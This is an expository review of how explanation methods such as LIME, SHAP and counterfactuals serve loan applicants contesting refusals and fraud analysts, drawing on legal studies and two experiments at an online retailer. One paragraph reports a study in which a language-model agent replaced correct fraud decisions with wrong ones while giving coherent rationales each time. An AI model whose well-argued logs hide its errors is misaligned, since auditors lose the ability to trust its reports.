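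Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examined this argument mathematically. They found that it provides weak evidence even when they assumed that the person's intuition is correct, which favours the explanation.

A counterfactual describes someone the model would approve who is almost identical to the applicant. This does not prove that the refusal was wrong, because a small difference can justify different decisions, as when one applicant is 17 and the other is 18 and therefore legally able to take out a loan. If the two should be treated alike, as a common intuition suggests, one of the decisions must be wrong, but it may be the approval.

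Another intuition is that a change in one input should always push the result in the same direction. LIME might show that asking for a larger loan would raise an applicant's chance of approval, which seems absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that, if LIME imitates the model closely enough, the model's estimate must be wrong for some application near hers. Her own estimate may still be right, or wrong by too little to affect the decision. Most models make errors somewhere, so a bank could accept that its model is wrong about a similar application and still stand by its decision. LIME therefore provides even weaker grounds for contesting a refusal than a counterfactual does.

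The proof does not cover ordinary SHAP, but Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a version of SHAP based on counterfactuals cannot reliably show even a nearby error, because it relies on predictions for applicants who differ greatly from the person concerned. They expect other explanation methods to have similar limits but have not proved it.

They also leave out refusals that are unjust for reasons other than a wrong prediction. A lender may treat people unlawfully even if its model predicts repayment accurately from age or neighbourhood. The age counterfactual is still useful for a complaint of that kind.

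### Evidence that could reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose giving people other evidence. The simplest is the data the lender used, with a way to enter different values and see the result. The applicant could change her debt to €3,000, see a score of 51 and send the bank a statement proving she had made the repayments. The bank could then uphold its refusal only by doubting its own model's score.

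Lenders could also report whether equally good models disagree about the applicant. Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting values, and 65 refuse her while 35 approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 35 of the models are wrong about her, so a model trained this way has at least a 35% chance of being wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues count such disagreement as evidence that can justify reversing a decision. That seems too strong, since the figure does not show which group of models is right, and in this example most of them reject her application. The disagreement is a good reason for a loan officer to examine the application, but a much weaker reason to approve it than the corrected debt.

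An applicant may also know something that the model doesn't take into account. If she has signed a contract for a better-paid job that starts next month, her score may poorly predict whether she will repay, even if it summarizes the three inputs correctly. The bank has no formula for the new contract, so a person must decide how much it should count.

These proposals would cost money, since lenders would have to pay for computing time to train extra models and for staff to read what applicants send. Unlimited queries could also reveal a lender's model. Freiesleben and colleagues respond that if a company can't give people the means to contest its decisions, perhaps it should not automate them. Training 100 models would be out of proportion for a €10 phone contract, but the company could still reasonably let the customer see her data and ask someone to correct it, which would catch the kind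 of error that is easiest to prove.

Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that the GDPR may already give people a right to all of this evidence. The judgment in CK's case clearly supports only part of that claim. People can see their data and check that it is correct, but the Court did not mention letting them query the model or compare models.

### Legal experts on technical explanations

In *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), legal experts found the usual technical explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Nine legal experts completed a questionnaire about an automated decision on a bank loan, and six legal professionals gave interviews. The researchers showed them SHAP attributions and contrastive explanations, which describe similar cases with a different outcome.

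State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts' views on compliance depended closely on whether an explanation would let people exercise their rights, which is also how the Court of Justice reasoned. The group was small and the researchers selected it deliberately, so the study identifies some specialists' objections but doesn't show how common they are.

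A method that suits one law may also fail another. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues derived requirements for explanations from data protection, fiduciary duties, and product safety and liability. They found that each field requires different properties and that existing methods do not fully meet these requirements, especially on fidelity and on stating how certain an explanation is. SmarterArticles reports that a 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that research meant to connect law with explainable AI mostly fails to do so.

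Górski goes further and calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", meaning that a company formally complies without helping anyone. He argues that consumers need a justification, which sets out the relevant facts, the legal and contractual rules, and an argument connecting them to the decision. He compares the bank to a court that relies on an expert. Nobody expects the judge to describe what went on in her brain, but she can't simply write that the expert decided the matter. Similarly, a bank should not simply write that the score was too low.

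This is a good description of what makes a refusal letter useful, but a justification can be sound without being the reason for the decision. Suppose a model refuses an applicant because of her postcode, and the bank argues convincingly in its letter that her debts are high for her income. She might pay them off without learning that her postcode was the reason. The Court's requirement to explain the principles "actually applied" should prevent such a letter. A lender should first use an explainer it has tested for fidelity to establish which factors determined the result, and then justify relying on them. It should remove from the model any factor it can't justify.

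The letter should also state what the reader can't conclude from it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a card to accompany each explanation. Researchers work out what an explanation method guarantees mathematically, then state plainly which conclusions it does and does not support. One of the paper's two examples is a card for counterfactuals in loan decisions.

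For the applicant aged 33, the letter could list the income, age and debt figures that the bank used and explain how each affected the decision. It could give two or three changes that would have led to approval, including a change in her age, and warn that these do not show whether the refusal was correct. It should also name someone at the bank who can correct the debt figure and reverse the decision.

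## Payment fraud: choosing an explainer by experiment

A refused borrower needs an explanation good enough to dispute the decision, but in payment fraud the main reader is a fraud analyst, who has a minute or so to decide whether an order is genuine. Two experiments tested explanations on analysts at one large online retailer. Jesus, Bento and colleagues ran the first (*How can I choose an explainer?*, 2021), and Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated it under more realistic conditions (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, 2024).

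The retailer's model, a random forest, gives each order a risk score from 0 to 1,000. Software approves orders that score below 500 (82.1% of them) and declines those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts review the orders in between, along with some that the retailer's own rules flag, so they mostly see orders with ambiguous scores. They check the addresses, the items, the buyer's device and the history of the card. Then they approve the order, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer.

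### What a wrong decision costs

If an analyst approves a fraudulent order, the retailer refunds the cardholder, loses the goods and pays a surcharge. If an analyst declines a genuine order, the retailer may lose the sale and the customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated these costs after consulting the analysts. An approved fraud costs three times the value of the order. A declined genuine order costs 0.8 times its value: a 50% chance of losing the sale, plus a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times as much. Their measure, percent dollar regret, is the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

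(3 × value of approved frauds + 0.8 × value of declined genuine orders) / (4 × value of all genuine orders)

The 4 stands for the order itself plus the future business.

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 orders of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. She approves eight frauds and declines ten genuine orders, so she is right 82 times and costs the retailer $3,200 of a possible $34,000, or 9.4%. A colleague approves only five frauds but declines 15 genuine orders, so he is right only 80 times but costs the retailer less, 7.9%.

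### What the analyst, the auditor and the customer need

The analyst needs an explanation that is ready when she opens the case, is quick to read and helps her overturn the model's mistakes. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that allows 200 milliseconds to prepare a card payment's data, score it and explain the result. The limit matters most for the payment itself, so a bank could approve or block the payment first and compute the analyst's explanation a moment later.

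Faster explanations can be less faithful. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict SHAP's Shapley values in one quick step. They tested eight versions of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in missing inputs. For six versions, the network's top input matched that of a slow, careful calculation at least 80% of the time, but for a version based on counterfactuals, it matched only 53% of the time.

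Auditors need a record that lets them reconstruct a decision. The bank should log the inputs, the score, the explanation and what the analyst did, in a form that reveals any tampering. Nobody has to read this record within a minute, so it can be much longer than what the analyst sees on screen.

A customer whose payment is blocked has different needs. Based on the accuracy and volume that Mestre and colleagues give, the bank's model would flag about 1,100 genuine payments a day. They suggest telling the cardholder, for example, that the payment would have gone through if it had been under £120 and the shop had been in her home country. That may reassure her, but if she is abroad, she mainly needs a quick way to prove who she is and complete the purchase. The explanation would also show a thief how to get the next payment approved, so the bank should verify her identity before sending it.

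### The 2021 experiment

Jesus and colleagues could not change the retailer's model, so they tested only post-hoc methods. Three analysts, all experienced users of the system, judged 1,300 past orders from the uncertain range, chosen so that half were fraudulent. The analysts could only approve or decline each order.

The analysts first saw the order data alone, then with the model's score, and finally with both the score and an explanation. The explanation listed six inputs, with those that raised the risk in red and those that lowered it in green. It came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a feature attribution tool for models made of decision trees.

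| What analysts saw | Orders | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Genuine orders declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 seconds |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 seconds |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 seconds |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 seconds |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 seconds |

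The score made analysts a quarter faster but lowered their accuracy almost to the 50% they would have got by guessing. Explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described that improvement as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not. Jesus and colleagues counted the drop caused by the score as significant (p = 0.08), using a looser threshold than usual.

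The three explainers often gave different reasons for the same score. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared about half of their six inputs, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared less than a quarter. LIME included the same input in almost 90% of its explanations, and analysts rated LIME less helpful than the other two for making quick decisions.

### The 2024 experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues went back to the same retailer and the same three analysts with orders they had not seen before.

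| Design choice | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent orders in the sample | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Main measure of correctness | Accuracy, frauds caught, false alarms | Share of revenue lost |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate |
| Fake explanations for comparison | None | Random inputs; irrelevant inputs |
| Orders for each condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
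| Questions after each decision | Only with explanations | In every condition |

The fake explanations tested whether the content of an explanation matters or only its presence. The random ones named inputs picked by chance, and the irrelevant ones named details such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Correct decisions | Escalated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
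| Data | 9.5% | 76.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 seconds |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 2.2% | 51.3 seconds |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 3.2% | 67.3 seconds |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 2.8% | 65.6 seconds |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 2.6% | 57.7 seconds |
| With random explanations | 9.0% | 82.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 seconds |
| With irrelevant explanations | 9.7% | 81.2% | 1.6% | 62.2 seconds |

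This time the score made analysts more accurate. They caught about the same share of frauds as before and improved only by declining fewer genuine orders. That is the cheaper kind of mistake, so the revenue lost hardly changed. The score also cut the average time per order by 28 seconds. About 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations, because the averages include a ten-minute penalty for each one.

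No explainer significantly changed the revenue lost, the accuracy or the escalation rate compared with the score alone. SHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds per order and TreeInterpreter by about 14. Analysts still said they were sure of their decisions over ten percentage points more often when they had explanations. They noticed that the fake explanations were poor and reported less confidence with them, but their decisions were about as good as with the real ones.

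### Why the conclusions changed

LIME produced both the highest accuracy and the largest loss of revenue, because analysts who saw it declined few genuine orders but caught only 39% of frauds. These differences may be due to chance, but a retailer that judged explainers by accuracy would have chosen the one that lost the most revenue. Approving every order would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition, and would have lost about 13% of revenue if all orders had the same value.

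The change in the fraud rate doesn't explain why the score looked harmful in 2021. If half of the orders in the second experiment had been fraudulent, and the analysts had caught the same share of fraudulent orders and declined the same share of legitimate ones, they would have been right about 65% of the time with the data alone and 69% with the score. The drop in 2021 may have come from chance, since each condition had only 200 orders, or from the lack of an option to escalate.

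The choice of comparison also matters. Analysts with explanations were faster than analysts with only the data, but the speedup came from the score rather than the explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a well-known study of SHAP with five anaesthesiologists because it compared predictions with explanations to no system at all, and never to predictions alone.

The second experiment also has limits. It used only three analysts, all the retailer had available. They saw the explanations in a fixed order, starting with SHAP and ending with the fake ones, and may have learned to ignore them along the way. The revenue figures are also imprecise. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, put the 90% confidence interval for the loss at 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone and 7.8% to 11.6% with SHAP. The experiment could easily have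 missed an explainer that reduced the loss by one percentage point, which would matter to a large retailer. It therefore gives stronger evidence for the slowdown than for the lack of any benefit.

### Why a faithful explanation may not help

A faithful explanation shows what drove the model's score, which may not help the analyst decide whether the order is fraudulent. Suppose an order scores high mainly because the delivery address is far from the cardholder's home. A perfectly faithful attribution ranks the address first whether the buyer is a thief or a cardholder sending a gift. The analyst could already see both addresses, and she still needs to know which of the two buyers placed the order.

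Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove a general version of this point in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. An explainer calculates its explanation from the inputs and the score, so someone who already has both and makes ideal use of them gains nothing from it. An explanation can help only people who can't process all that information, by directing their attention. Fraud analysts have over 100 inputs and a minute to review them, so the proof does not rule out a benefit for them. To help, the explanation has to point to what separates fraud from genuine orders, and fidelity scores do not measure whether it does.

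Martin and colleagues looked for such information without using people. They trained models to detect fraud from what the analysts had seen and compared the revenue each would have lost. The loss was 9.7% with the score alone and between 7.1% and 10.3% with explanations, but the differences were not statistically significant. Each model learned from only 1,000 orders and could have missed a weak signal. Still, a retailer could run this test before taking up its analysts' time.

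They also tested removing the rest of the order data, leaving only the score and TreeInterpreter's six inputs, and the simulated loss rose only from 7.1% to 7.2%. Using an explainer to choose what analysts see first might therefore save them time. In interviews with Amarasinghe and colleagues, the analysts asked for a similar interface that used the explanations to direct them to the relevant details, but nobody has tested this design with them.

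Oliveira e Silva and colleagues directly compared explanations' technical scores with people's responses. Their 37 participants made 3,735 decisions about fraud, credit and other risks. None of the eight versions of the Shapley value significantly improved participants' accuracy, but three significantly raised their confidence. One common fidelity test removes the inputs an explanation ranks highest and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Another puts them back and measures how quickly the model's confidence returns. The version that did best on each test was among the three that participants found most confusing. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts, but the retailer's experiment and the study of sleep scorers also found higher confidence without better decisions.

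Written reasons can fail in the same way. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) tested a language-model agent that investigated uncertain cases among simulated payments. The agent was right in 65.0% of these cases, while a simple cut-off on the fraud model's score was right in 71.7%. Where the two disagreed, the agent had usually replaced a correct decision with a wrong one. It gave a coherent rationale each time, so its errors would seem well argued to an auditor who read only the log.

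### Scoring the audiences against one another

Mestre and colleagues try to choose explainers for all audiences at once, without an experiment. Their example is a bank whose model has 250 trees and 87 inputs and scores about 4.2 million payments a day. The bank is a representative profile, not a real deployment, and no analyst or customer took part, although Mestre and colleagues call the exercise a validation.

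Their framework rates five explanation methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties and combines the ratings into three scores:

- Compliance = 0.6 × auditability + 0.4 × traceability
- Users = 0.6 × comprehensibility + 0.4 × actionability
- Developers = 0.5 × fidelity + 0.4 × usefulness for debugging + 0.1 × efficiency

Because the bank's model blocks payments without human approval, the compliance score is multiplied by 1.15 and the user score by 1.10, up to a maximum of 5. SHAP gets 3 for auditability and 4 for traceability, so its compliance score is 3.4 × 1.15 = 3.91. The overall score gives compliance and users a weight of 0.4 each and developers 0.2. The last column shows the result of moving 0.1 of the weight from compliance to users.

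| Method | Compliance | Users | Developers | Overall | Overall, more weight on users | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from a surrogate tree | 5.00 | 2.86 | 3.80 | 3.90 | 3.69 | Too slow for live use |
| SHAP | 3.91 | 3.30 | 4.70 | 3.82 | 3.76 | Under 50 ms |
| Counterfactuals | 2.76 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3.80 | 4.03 | About 100 ms |
| LIME | 2.76 | 4.40 | 3.50 | 3.56 | 3.73 | About 80 ms |
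| Similar cases | 2.30 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 3.52 | 3.79 | About 60 ms |

That small change moves the surrogate rules from first place to last and puts counterfactuals first. The ratings matter as much as the weights. Mestre and colleagues also multiply the overall score by the efficiency rating, which gives SHAP a clear lead over counterfactuals, 15.3 to about 11.4. If SHAP's efficiency were 3 instead of 4, the two would tie exactly. Mestre and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are rough judgements and that they have not tested how sensitive the results are to the weights.

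They recommend SHAP for every payment, counterfactuals for disputed or reviewed payments, and a weekly set of surrogate rules for auditors. Choosing methods by audience is sensible and more robust than the ranking, because the separate scores show each method's strengths. But fidelity counts only towards the developers' score, so the surrogate rules get full marks for compliance even though they may give a different result from the model for the payment an auditor is investigating. For that payment, the auditor needs the logged score and an attribution calculated from the model itself.

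The user score has a similar gap, because it covers both fraud analysts and the staff who talk to customers but doesn't measure whether either group makes better decisions. For analysts, a bank could instead use the time and revenue measured in the retailer's experiment, where SHAP added about 16 seconds per order and saved no detectable revenue. On that evidence, the bank could store SHAP values for its auditors and leave them off the analysts' screen until a trial against the model's score alone shows that they save money.
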